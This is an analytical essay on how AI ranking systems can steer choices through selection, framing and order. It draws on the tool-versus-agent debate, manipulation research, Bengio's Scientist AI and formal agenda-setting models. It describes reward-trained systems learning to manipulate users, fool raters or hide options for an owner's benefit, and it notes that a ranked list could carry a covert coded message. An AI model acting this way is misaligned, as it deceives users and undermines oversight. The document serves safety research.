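# How an AI That Only Ranks Options Can Steer Choices Through Selection, Description and Order

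## What a ranking system controls when it shows a list

A ranking system is an AI system that scores options and shows them in order, but leaves it to a person to carry any of them out. Search engines, route planners and shopping sites work this way. Some researchers who worry about far more capable AI have proposed the same arrangement as a safety measure, with the AI analyzing the options and a person deciding. How much control the person has over the decision depends on how much the system has already determined by making the list.

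Suppose a town council asks a ranking system for ways to protect the houses near a river from floods. The system scores 1,000 possible plans and shows ten, and the council picks one of the ten. The system controls which ten plans appear, how each is described, and which comes first, even though it recommends nothing and every word on the screen is true. The display is everything the council sees, including the plans, their descriptions and their order. The option set is the plans that appear in the display, out of all that could have appeared.

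Selecting the list narrows the options more than the council's final choice does. Picking one plan out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves roughly one. Cutting 1,000 plans to ten takes between six and seven of those answers, which leaves about three for the council. The scores don't fully determine which ten plans the system shows. The ten highest-scoring plans may all be versions of the same embankment, a few metres longer or shorter. A designer might prefer to show different kinds of plan, such as one embankment, one pumping station and one scheme for buying out the lowest houses, and would then replace some high-scoring plans with lower-scoring ones.

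The system also chooses how to describe each option. It can say that a plan keeps 90 of 100 houses dry in a severe flood, or that it leaves ten of them under water. Describing the same option in different but equally accurate ways is called framing. Descriptions can leave out important facts, since a plan has a cost, a building time, a risk of failure and an effect on the view from the bridge, and the screen may have room for only two of these. The system could sort the plans by score, cost, building time or name. The score depends on how much weight the formula gives to money against dry houses, and a small change in the weights can swap the first plan with the fourth.

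A system that picks ten plans out of 1,000 and puts them in order can make about 10^30 different lists. If it can also choose between two accurate descriptions of each plan, the number is 1,024 times larger. No sensible designer would show nearly any of these lists, and the count doesn't measure influence, because readers may react to most of them in much the same way. But it gives an idea of how little a system is limited by having to describe the plans truthfully.

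### Tools, oracles and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an influential statement of the idea that an AI could stop at showing its results. He first worked it out in a correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They were arguing about whether a computer that can predict the consequences of actions could simply report them, and Karnofsky offered Google Maps as an example. The user enters a destination, and the program shows a route and a map for inspecting it, but doesn't drive the car. The user can add a constraint, such as a preferred road, and get a new route.

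A few days later Karnofsky wrote the idea as a short program. It turns the user's request into a measure of value, goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, and keeps the highest-scoring action. It then calls a function named "report". Tallinn answered that the prediction function worried him, and much of the later correspondence is about prediction and whether such a machine would end up rewriting itself. The controls in the flood example are in the report function. Karnofsky described that function only briefly. He said it would resemble the Google Maps interface, break the action into its parts, and show predictions for different times and assumptions. Tallinn did list manipulative answers among the possible side effects, but only briefly, near the end.

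The following year, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), an essay about a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A itself, the intermediate outcomes A would probably cause, and other actions that also score high on P. An agent skips the summary and executes A. In the flood example, P might be the number of houses kept dry per million spent. A tool would then show the user the highest-scoring plans, while an agent would start building the top one.

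On this account, the tool uses P in its calculation but has no instruction to raise P through what it prints. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, and so could always choose to have it summarise the calculation. His example was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which could show its top candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of them aloud. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence in general can be separated this way.

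The 2011 code reports only the leading action, but the 2012 summary also includes other high-scoring actions, so something has to determine which ones and how many. At the opposite extreme, a reader's comment under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the essay, treats a tool as something like a function that takes a table of values and returns the number of the option with the highest one. Such a function has hardly any display, and it is of little use to a town council, which needs the plan in words, the alternatives and some account of what would happen. Each of those additions makes the output more useful but also gives the system one more thing to determine.

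An oracle looks similar to a tool from outside. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A tool would count as an oracle by that definition alone, and in 2011 Karnofsky did call his Google Maps machine a form of oracle. In the essay he distinguished the two by what drives the answer. The oracles in the discussions he had seen act to maximize a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, while a tool as he describes it has no such function. Some of those discussions were about a hostile system that humans hold captive in a box. Karnofsky and Tallinn had also talked about a system whose utility function is so carefully designed that helpful answers score best.

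The council can't tell just by looking at a screen of ten flood plans whether a tool or an oracle produced it. A tool would have used a fixed layout rule to turn the scores into a list. If an oracle produced the screen, and its reward is the rating the council gives the answer, then the screen is its one permitted action, and it shows whichever of the 10^30 possible lists it predicts will earn the best rating. Karnofsky concluded that a tool gives no reason to expect trickery in its display, but his critics dispute this.

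The term "ranking system" covers both tools and oracles because it describes what a machine does, not what drives it. A shopping site's ranking system trained on purchases is closer to an oracle than the word "tool" suggests, because its training rewards displays based on what customers do after seeing them.

### Why no list is neutral

Behavioural economists call the arrangement of the setting in which people choose "choice architecture". A nudge is a feature of that arrangement that changes behaviour predictably without removing options or materially changing incentives. Placing fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning sweets is not, because it removes an option.

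Moving a flood plan from fourth place to first is a nudge if readers respond to position. Whether leaving 990 plans off the screen is a nudge depends on how easily the council can reach them. If a visible button brings up the rest, the omission is a nudge, because seeing them takes only a little effort. If the council has no way to reach them, the system has removed those options, which is more than a nudge. Many cases fall in between, because a button can be more or less easy to find.

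It would be convenient to have a neutral list and to count every departure from it as influence. The obvious candidates all fail:

- A random order treats the plans equally over many councils, but each council still sees one particular plan at the top.
- An alphabetical order favours plans whose names begin with A.
- A complete list of 1,000 plans still has a first page, and few councils will reach the last.
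- A list that matches what the council would choose "on its own" assumes a choice made with no display at all. If choices depend on the display, there may be no such choice to match.

Wording has the same problem. "Ninety dry" and "ten flooded" are both accurate, and printing the two together still puts one of them first.

Researchers who study recommender systems, which select what a platform's users see, face this difficulty too. To work out how far a recommender has changed people, they need to know what those people would have been like without it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note that "without it" could mean with random recommendations, with the newest items first, with a competitor's system, or with no platform at all. These baselines can give different answers, and the authors think the choice of baseline hides a value judgement.

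The way round this is to compare two displays and to name both. Steering is a change in what people choose that a change in the display causes, while the underlying options and facts stay the same. In symbols, let p(x | d) be the share of people who choose option x when they see display d. The steering towards x in going from display d to display d′ is

p(x | d′) − p(x | d).

Suppose 100 councils see a list of ten plans with the pumping station in sixth place, and 12 choose it. Another 100 councils see the same plans in the same words, but with the pumping station and the top plan swapped, and 21 choose the station. If chance decided which councils saw which list, the best estimate is that the second list steers choices towards the station by nine percentage points, compared with the first. Leaving the station off the list reduces its share to zero if councils can only pick from the list.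 Order and wording, by contrast, affect choices only if readers respond to them, and how strongly they respond has to be measured by experiment.

By design, this measure doesn't show which list brought out what the councils really wanted, because swapping the lists only changes the sign of the nine-point shift. It also doesn't separate welcome influence from unwelcome influence. If the second list adds that the embankment will need rebuilding after 20 years, and the councils turn away from the embankment for that reason, the shift counts as steering, even though most people would call the addition good information.

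### Steering that a system selects for, and manipulation

A list can steer choices without anyone intending it to. If a designer sorts the flood plans by name and readers favour the top of the list, the Abbey Lane embankment gains votes that it would have lost under a name later in the alphabet, even though the sorting rule takes no account of votes.

Optimised steering is steering that occurs because the system selected the display for its effect on the user. A system might try many displays on many councils and keep the ones that earn the highest ratings. If a certain wording of the embankment plan reliably leaves councils content, the system keeps that wording. It needs only trial and error and a record of results, not ill will or an understanding of psychology. Optimised steering isn't always harmful, since the wording the system keeps may be the clearest one.

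One way to tell the two apart is to change how people react. If readers began to favour the bottom of a list, the alphabetical list would stay as it was, but a system that earns its reward through the councils' choices would, after some retraining, move the profitable plan to the bottom. Carroll and colleagues describe a test of this type, which they take from earlier work on defining agents. Under that test, a system that adapts to keep or increase its influence on a person appears to be planning for that influence.

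Manipulation is a narrower and more contested idea. Carroll and colleagues set out four things its definition might depend on (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. If the system's outputs affect the user's beliefs, and those beliefs affect the reward, the system has an incentive to change the beliefs. It may never act on this incentive, for instance because it had too little data or training to learn how.

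Intent is the requirement closest to the line between accidental and optimised steering. Under the paper's definition, a behaviour is intended if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One formal version requires that the system had alternatives and that the action it took was at least as good as any of them, judged by its own model of the world and its own utility function. This is hard to check in a language model, whose model of the world, if it has one, is implicit in its parameters. Optimised steering requires only that a display was kept because it worked, even if nothing in the system resembles a plan.

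Covertness and harm also concern the position of the person who chooses. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded, while people who know and do not assent are being coerced. Ranked lists are hard to classify this way because the council knows it is reading one but doesn't see the 990 other plans or the sentence that the system could have used instead. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much of this a person must be unaware of before the influence counts as covert.

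They cite a proposal that an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. This again raises the question of what to compare the action's outcome with. Some researchers have avoided that question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but this seems too broad. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more. Its whole purpose is to change what the students believe, and a student could reasonably ask for it.

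In their account, deception is only one kind of manipulation, and true statements can also manipulate. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about recent crashes that really happened. A ranking system that prints only accurate sentences could therefore still manipulate by choosing which ones to print.

Selection can also go beyond manipulation. Carroll and colleagues use a definition of coercion as limiting a person's acceptable choices to one, and they note that search engines determine the set from which their users choose. If users depend on that set and the system hides results to serve its own objective, it could be said to hold coercive power over them. In the flood example, the system would show the council one workable plan and nine hopeless ones. The council could read every line carefully, without being misled by wording or position, and still have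 only one acceptable choice.

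## Arguments about whether a ranking system has reason to steer

Even if a designer tries to keep opinions out of a ranking by having the system only score and sort the flood plans, the scores will contain judgements about what matters. For example, suppose three plans each get one mark out of ten for protection and another for affordability. The embankment gets 9 and 3, the pumping station 6 and 7, and the buyout of the lowest houses 5 and 6. Sorting the plans means combining each pair of marks into one, usually by multiplying protection by a weight w and affordability by 1 − w, then adding the results. The totals are 3 + 6w for the embankment, 7 − w for the pumping station and 6 − w for the buyout.

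| Weight on protection | Embankment | Pumping station | Buyout | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.6 | Pumping station, buyout, embankment |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | Pumping station, embankment, buyout |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 | Embankment, pumping station, buyout |

The embankment moves from last place in the top row to first in the bottom row, although the plans have not changed. It overtakes the buyout when w passes 3/7 and the pumping station when w passes 4/7. Few councils could say whether their own w is above or below 4/7. The marks raise the same difficulty as the weights. If the designer gives zero for affordability to the most expensive plan imaginable, instead of the most expensive one on file, the marks for real plans bunch together and cost counts for less, much as if its weight had fallen.

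The system could avoid weights by ranking one plan above another only when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, which decision theorists call dominance. The pumping station dominates the buyout because it scores higher on both attributes. But dominance doesn't rank the embankment against either plan, so the system still has to show two of the three pairs in an order that dominance doesn't determine. Dominance also depends on which attributes the designer thought of. A power cut can stop a pumping station, while a family that has taken the buyout and moved away is safe from the flood. If reliability is added as a third attribute, the pumping station no longer dominates the buyout, and no pair is ranked.

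Someone has to choose a criterion before options can be ranked. "Protection" from floods could mean the number of houses kept dry or the value of the damage avoided, and the second meaning favours plans that protect expensive houses. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score in schools, hospitals and welfare agencies. Ji argues that the system has helped define what the decision is about before anyone decides, so the options aren't neutral. The argument is philosophical and leaves open how much these definitions change what people do.

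Ranking also requires judging what counts as a separate option and where the list ends. If the screen has room for only two plans, the council won't see the embankment at a weight of 0.4 or the buyout at a weight of 0.5. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) gives an extreme example of a list filled with near-duplicates. Someone asks a very capable tool to prevent human suffering, and it lists killing everyone with an engineered plague, then with nuclear weapons, then with tiny robots, and so on for many pages. The plans that people would want might never appear. Armstrong still thought such a list worth having, because it would show the programmers that the machine had misunderstood them.

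A clerk ranking the plans by hand would have to make the same judgements, and any set of weights steers the council relative to some other set. Karnofsky and his critics disagreed about whether anything inside a ranking system would push these judgements, and the accompanying wording, towards whatever influences the reader.

### Whether scoring and display can be kept apart

Karnofsky claimed that a tool has no reason to trick its user, though he accepted that it could make ordinary mistakes. In a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that a tool may misread a question, score the options badly and put the wrong one first. He still called it a category error to say that such a program wants something. He knew that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps, but he thought this showed only that the mathematics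 is flexible.

In his 2011 correspondence with Karnofsky, Tallinn doubted that it is easy to say which programs have no goals. He argued that an oracle might have the implicit goal of making its answer as likely as possible to be true, and that nearly every AI system contains parts explicitly designed to maximise something. Karnofsky replied that he had often heard this argument, but that it had never made sense to him except for programs that rewrite their own code or collect their own data. His reply included the short program described earlier.

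Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 that the program's first line, which builds a utility function from the user's request, assumes that the machine already understands what people mean. He also pointed out that no route planner tries every possible action, as the program's loop does. A planner short of time might use a search method that follows estimates of the remaining distance and guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best one. The route it finds then depends on the details of the search. A flood plan can therefore be missing from a council's list because the search never reached it, whatever its score would have been.

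Yudkowsky argued that the last line, the call to "report", is far from trivial. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can tell a player to move a pawn, but the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody can read. A medical system might name a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein folds as claimed. Users who have to take enough of these answers on trust will demand ones they can understand. The program then has to predict what its reader will understand and choose an explanation on that basis. Yudkowsky said that a formal version of the friendly phrase "describe the consequences to the user" would be something like an instruction to model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs will match the world, and select the explanation accordingly.

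He illustrated the danger with an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. If the program scores its answers on cost and accuracy, this one gets a perfect score on both. The disease is gone at no cost, and the forecast came true because the patient read it. Other criteria lead to different failures. A program that scores the goodness of the result might print a false forecast if believing it leads people to what the program counts as good. One that scores the patient's happiness would favour answers that persuade people to take drugs.

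The example works only if the program scores what happens after the patient reads the answer. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that the prediction function could predict either what follows if people carry out an action or what follows if the computation outputs that action. On the first reading, the program compares drugs and operations as though the patient had already agreed to each, so the score leaves out any despair the answer causes. On the second, the patient's reaction is part of the outcome, so the program can score the effects of a frightening sentence against those of surgery. Karnofsky's program passes the function an action and a body of data, which doesn't settle which reading is right, though his comparison with Google Maps suggests the first.

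Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that ordinary software has solved the display problem many times. Google Maps doesn't process roads the way a driver thinks about them, yet its results are easy to inspect. Yudkowsky thought the comparison too generous, since Google Maps is much simpler than the systems under discussion. Even the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, which makes it hard to say why it made any given prediction. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had good interfaces for finding out. Another participant made what seems the more useful point. A programmer knew in advance that a line on a map is a good way to show a route, but a tool for arbitrary problems would have to work out for itself what a useful display looks like, guided by some criterion of usefulness.

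Armstrong also thought that nearly the whole problem lies in the summary. The best plan for a hard goal will rarely be as easy to understand as "build an embankment". It may be a long list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, which the user can judge only by its summary. So the system needs a criterion for a good summary. If the criterion is that people in the future will agree the summary was good, a plan to damage everyone's brains, summarised as "cure all humans", passes because nobody is left who would object. If the criterion is instead an objective definition that leaves out something people care about, such as making their own decisions, nothing stops the system from sacrificing it.

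Armstrong added that people can't fix the criterion by comparing sample summaries either, because they don't know what the summaries describe. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which he thought would be better than releasing an agent but still a weak safeguard.

He also described a form of selection that needs no dishonest wording. Suppose the system scores plans by what they would achieve when people try to carry them out. A plan to kill named people one after another would score badly, because someone would stop it after the second death. The top plans will be ones that people don't stop, either because they like them or because they notice the trouble too late. Plans that bring users back for more advice will also score well, since further advice makes most plans work better. Armstrong also considered that a system that keeps adjusting its list to the expected reaction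 might settle on a single plan too attractive to refuse. He concluded that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent.

A commenter objected that this misdescribes a tool. In the commenter's view, an oracle gains something from the effect of its answer, whereas a tool only reports which plans have the highest P, the quantity the user asked about, and doesn't choose its output to raise P. If the user wants a sturdy bridge, the tool lists designs that would be sturdy if built. The kind of system Armstrong describes would instead look for the list that would lead to a sturdy bridge once the engineers had read it.

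Another commenter replied that everything depends on what P includes. If P accounts for how people respond to seeing the plan, the score again includes the effect of showing it. Leaving their response out deprives the designer of the most natural measure of a good plan, which is what happens when people receive it. For example, a beautiful bridge design is never built if no engineer will accept it. The commenter added that counting people's reactions can also make a list more sensible, since a plan to kill everyone is useless if nobody will carry it out.

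The commenters' reply seems right if the program scores plans as though someone had already carried them out and prints the scores by a fixed rule. Such a program can be wrong or unreadable, but its display doesn't depend on the reader's reactions. Yudkowsky and Armstrong seem right that the rule stops being fixed once designers want explanations that people can follow or plans that people adopt.

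### Four objectives for a display

These arguments assume at least four different purposes for a display. Karnofsky had in mind a display that reports the scores. In Yudkowsky's formal version, the display is meant to make the user's beliefs accurate. Armstrong's version, a summary that people will later call good, is meant to win the user's approval. Where the system scores a plan by what happens after people see it, the display is meant to lead to the best outcome.

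A small example separates them. Plans A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 3, and the screen has room for two. When users see A and B, they take A 20% of the time and B the other 80%. When they see A and C, they take A 90% of the time. The expected value of each display is

A and B: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4

A and C: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3.

A system that reports scores shows the two best plans, A and B. A system driven by outcomes shows A and C, because replacing B with C raises the expected value by 0.9. Showing B and C can't help, since neither is worth more than 8. Both systems print only true statements. By the measure of steering defined earlier, switching from the first display to the second steers users towards A by 70 percentage points.

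Under the accuracy objective, the best display depends on what users assume about a plan they can't see. Suppose they guess that any hidden plan is worth 5. Hiding B then leaves an error of 3 and hiding C an error of 2, so showing A and B keeps their beliefs most accurate. If they guess 7, the errors are 1 and 4, so showing A and C is better. A system that aims for accuracy therefore needs a model of what users assume, and it may hide a good plan because they already expect hidden plans to be good.

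Under the approval objective, whether the system has reason to steer depends on a different fact about users, which is how they rate each screen. If A and B leave them torn while A and C make the decision feel easy, they may rate the second screen higher. They may also resent a screen that includes a plainly bad plan. The example doesn't include their ratings, which can't be inferred from the values 10, 8 and 3.

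Let d be a display, v(x) the value of plan x, b(x | d) the value the user believes x to have after seeing d, r(d) the expected rating, and p(x | d) the share of users who choose x.

| Objective | What the system looks for | What it must predict about users | Display chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report scores | The plans with the highest v(x) | Nothing | A and B |
| Accurate beliefs | The smallest gaps between b(x \| d) and v(x) | What they will believe | Depends on their guess about missing plans |
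| Approval | The highest r(d) | How they will rate the screen | Depends on their taste |
| Best outcome | The highest sum of p(x \| d) × v(x) | Which plan they will take | A and C |

Only the first row has no term for the user's response. If users began to take A 99% of the time even with B beside it, the outcome-driven system would show B again, because a screen with both would then be worth 9.98. The score-reporting system would show A and B throughout. It still affects what people choose, but it doesn't select the display for that effect.

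If the outcome-driven system could show one plan alone, it would show A and collect the full 10. If a rule requires two plans on every screen, the system can still steer by showing C alongside A, because C draws few people away from A.

Leaving out B seems to help users if the values are correct. But 80% of users prefer B when they see it, and they may know something that the scores omit. If B's true value to them is b, showing it is better when 0.2 × 10 + 0.8b > 9.3, or b > 9.125. So if B's score is too low by a little over one point, leaving it out makes users worse off. Once B is off the screen, nobody can choose it, so the system no longer receives the choices that might have revealed the error.

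### How training on reactions changes the objective

Training can move a ranking system from the first row of the table to the last even if no one explicitly programs it to consider outcomes. Suppose engineers let the system adjust its own formula and reward it with the value of whatever plan each user adopts. They might use REINFORCE, a standard learning method that makes a display more likely after it has earned a high reward. If the system begins by showing the two screens equally often, the screen with A and B earns 8,400 points per thousand users and the screen with A and C earns 9,300, so training leads the system to show A and C more often.

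How strongly the system is pushed to steer depends on the reward. If the engineers count only how often users adopt the top-ranked plan, the two screens score 200 and 900 per thousand, and the pressure to drop B becomes much stronger. If they count clicks, training favours whatever makes people click. If they use star ratings, the third row of the table applies.

The result can look like an honest list of scores. In the flood example, training might raise the weight on protection from 0.4 to 0.6 because councils adopt more plans when the embankment comes first. The screen would still show plans in descending order of score, and the code would still have one function that scores and another that displays. But the scores would now depend partly on how councils react to the ranking. Keeping the two functions separate, as Karnofsky proposed, doesn't prevent this if the scoring function is trained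 on users' reactions.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern, describes such a case at YouTube, which upgraded its recommender from predicting the next video to learning with REINFORCE. In a May 2019 talk, the work's lead author said the gain came from accounting for the downstream effects of recommendations, which predictive models ignore. The new system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending what was already familiar, and the speaker called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. This is good evidence that engineers at YouTube saw the change in users as part of the benefit. It doesn't show what the different state was, or whether users were better or worse off in it. Measuring that would require one of the baselines that Carroll and colleagues found so hard to choose.

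Gwern applies the same reasoning to Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. Google presumably runs constant tests on its users and keeps the versions that raise usage and advertising revenue, and it adds drivers' movements to its data. On this account, the program has become a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. Gwern infers the tests from how the company generally works and doesn't document them. Still, the argument shows that the learning can happen outside the program. If a company tries two layouts and keeps the one that more people act on, that layout survives because of its effect on users, even if both layouts are fixed code.

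The approval objective also has a problem, because raters can't see everything they are rating. Gwern notes that people who rate language model output for OpenAI easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong, or that would take long research to check. A display trained on such ratings will come to favour what looks right to a hurried reader. The technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, often trains a second neural network to predict how a person would rate an output, then trains the main system to score well on those predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, describes this training as a search for whatever behaviour earns the most reward.

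A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is perfect. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end. A ranking system rewarded for helping councils choose well might likewise learn to make the plan it ranks first easy to accept, if doing so coincided with good choices in training. The paper focuses on systems with harmful goals, and it warns that such a system's manipulation could be as slight as nudging a person who is choosing between two actions. A ranked list gives the system an opportunity to do this every time someone reads it.

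Training doesn't always produce steering. If users respond to the display mainly by noticing which plan is better, rewarding the system when a plan is adopted mostly teaches it to put good plans first. The argument shows that an incentive to steer exists, but experiments are needed to measure how often a real system acts on it.

Gwern further argues that competition will keep pushing designers this way. One reason is that people limit how fast decisions can be made. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only halve the total. Another is that people may add little. In advanced chess, where humans and computers play as teams, the humans at one stage chose among moves the computer suggested, as a council does with a ranking system. Gwern says that by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, and that the human contribution has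 since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Gwern also claims that systems that can act learn better than those that can't, because they can choose which data to collect. These arguments bear much more on whether people will keep building tools than on whether a tool, once built, steers its user. The chess example is an imperfect guide to a town council, which, unlike chess, has no agreed measure of success.

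### Scientist AI

Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, have tried to design a training process that never uses the user's reactions. The core of their design, called Scientist AI, is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. LawZero blames much of the trouble with current models on the usual way of training assistants. Training a model to please means training it to "care" about the effects of its outputs, in the minimal sense that those effects influence what it outputs.

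The design relies on two measures, the first of which concerns how the data are recorded. Ordinary text contains boasts, lies, requests and jokes, and a system that learns to continue it may learn the writers' goals along with their words. So Scientist AI would record most sources as facts about who said what and when. If a builder claims in a brochure that an embankment will last a century, the data would record that the builder made the claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code would enter as facts about the world.

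The second measure, consequence-invariance, requires every training update to depend only on the fixed data and the starting assumptions, and never on what happened after someone read an output (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). LawZero explains the reason with a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the forecast come true. A predictor could gain from the same trick only if its training rewarded it for events that its own answers had caused. The measure is meant to prevent training from moving a system from the first row of the table above into the others.

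The Predictor can still forecast how people will react to an answer if asked, and the safety mechanism depends on this. Before the surrounding program, called the scaffold, releases an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the probability of some listed harm with and without the answer's release. If the difference is too large, the scaffold prints "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the method a 55% chance of working and puts the chance of harm from saying so at 30%, so the scaffold withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues compare the two estimates as log-odds. If the risk without the answer were 1%, a figure added here for illustration, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

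In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the programme, Bengio says that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Withholding alone gives a ranking system a good deal of power. If a scaffold refuses to give plan B's score because of a forecast about the reader, it removes B from the comparison. It differs from the outcome-driven system because people write the list of harms and the threshold in code that others can inspect.

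Bengio and colleagues also offer a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to get past the safety check by consistently underestimating harm across many questions, and very few possible Predictors do that. Training doesn't reward harm, so it doesn't directly favor those few. The proof assumes that dangerous Predictors are this rare and that training behaves in the required way. It also defines harm by what the available evidence would lead one to expect, so it doesn't cover dangers the data don't reveal. The step that sorts facts from claims so far has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

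The rarity argument applies better to a large catastrophe than to a slightly distorted ranking, because one wrong score is enough to put B above A, and that isn't rare. The other half of the argument still helps with small distortions. If training never rewards influence, the wrong scores shouldn't consistently favour the system or its owner. The steering would then be accidental, and the council could hope to find it by checking the scores against events.

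Critics doubt that the design can deliver what it promises. *AI and World Models* (2026) objects that LawZero plans to build both the model of the world and the reasoning part from neural networks. It argues that nobody can prove general results about such a network because nobody has a workable theory of what it has learned. The 2026 proof tries to avoid this problem by reasoning about all the Predictors that training might produce, but someone would still have to check whether its assumptions hold for a real network. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues more broadly that a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as an agent.

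Another objection is that a forecaster whose forecasts change events will be less accurate if it ignores those changes. For example, people may leave their homes because of a published flood forecast. Scientist AI can take this into account when a question mentions the forecast itself, but a user who wants a single number has to decide which question to ask. Counterfactual oracles, described in a later section, are one attempt to deal with this problem.

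Yudkowsky's problem of the report step also arises in this design. A probability alone won't satisfy a council, so Scientist AI includes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, as a proof sketch bears on a theorem. The Predictor judges whether each statement is true, and the system can print the statements as an explanation. It therefore selects among explanations, as Yudkowsky said any such system must. It selects them by whether they improve the prediction, regardless of how the reader reacts. As a result, the council may be unable to follow an explanation that helps the machine. If engineers then tuned the Explainer on readers' ratings, they would bring back the approval objective.

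*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), each of which comes in degrees. This view is more cautious than Karnofsky's, which classed a program as either a tool or an agent. It also fits ranking systems better, because they can do only one kind of thing but have a great many lists to choose from.

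The scaffold, not the Predictor, makes the list, and a few lines of code determine which of the four objectives it serves. One scaffold could request the probability that each plan keeps 90 houses dry and sort the answers. Another could request the probability that users take A when they see A and B, and again when they see A and C. If the Predictor honestly and accurately returned 0.2 and 0.9, the scaffold would show A and C. In 2011, Tallinn warned Karnofsky that anyone could connect an oracle to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and they leave deliberate misuse outside the scope of the proof.

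## Formal models of what control over a list can achieve

A ranking system can steer readers only as far as their reactions allow, even if it has a strong reason to steer. Economists and political scientists have worked out how far someone who controls the options, or the information about them, can influence people who are free to choose. Most of their models assume rational readers, so the results don't depend on readers being inattentive or favoring options at the top of the page. Several of the models predate the debate about AI, but they can be applied to a ranking system by putting it in the role of whoever sets the agenda or supplies the evidence.

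### Counting the possible displays

A system that shows k of N options in order can produce N!/(N − k)! different displays, where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. For ten plans out of 1,000, this gives the earlier figure of about 10^30. In information theory, such a number is expressed in bits, each equal to one yes-or-no answer, and the list of ten carries about 99.6 bits. Ten plans can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so order accounts for about 21.8 bits and the selection of plans for the other 77.8.

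If the council always adopted the top plan, the system would need only ten bits, a tenth of its capacity, to determine the result. It could use the whole list to send a coded message of 21 letters to anyone who had the key.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, but it can have enormous effects. Suppose a council asks the system whether the dam upstream will hold, and will evacuate 5,000 people if the answer is no. The number of bits depends on how many different answers the system can give, not on how much their consequences differ.

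A cap on bits limits how precisely a system can steer the outcome. If a reader reacts predictably, b bits let the system choose among at most 2^b outcomes. With one bit, it can't select the plan it ranks highest out of 1,000. It can only choose between what the council would do after a "yes" and what it would do after a "no". The council is safe if both outcomes are acceptable, and some of the oracle designs in a later section rely on this. But ten such answers in a row let the system choose among up to 1,024 outcomes.

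### Choosing the options for a rational reader

Suppose a ranking system has accurate figures for what each of five flood plans is worth to a council. It also assigns the plans values of its own, perhaps because its owner earns commissions from builders. If the council adopts none of the plans, it keeps its old defences.

| Option | Value to the council | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Embankment | 9 | 2 |
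| Pumping station | 7 | 5 |
| Buyout | 6 | 3 |
| Storage basin | 5 | 8 |
| Dredging | 3 | 10 |
| Old defences (fallback) | 4 | 0 |

The council in this example is fully rational. It knows the value of every plan it sees, ignores order and wording, and takes the best plan on the list unless the old defences are better. When it sees all five plans, it picks the embankment and the system gets 2. When it sees only the storage basin, it accepts, because the basin is worth 5 to it and the old defences are worth 4, and the system gets 8. The system would get even more from dredging, but the council would rather keep its old defences.

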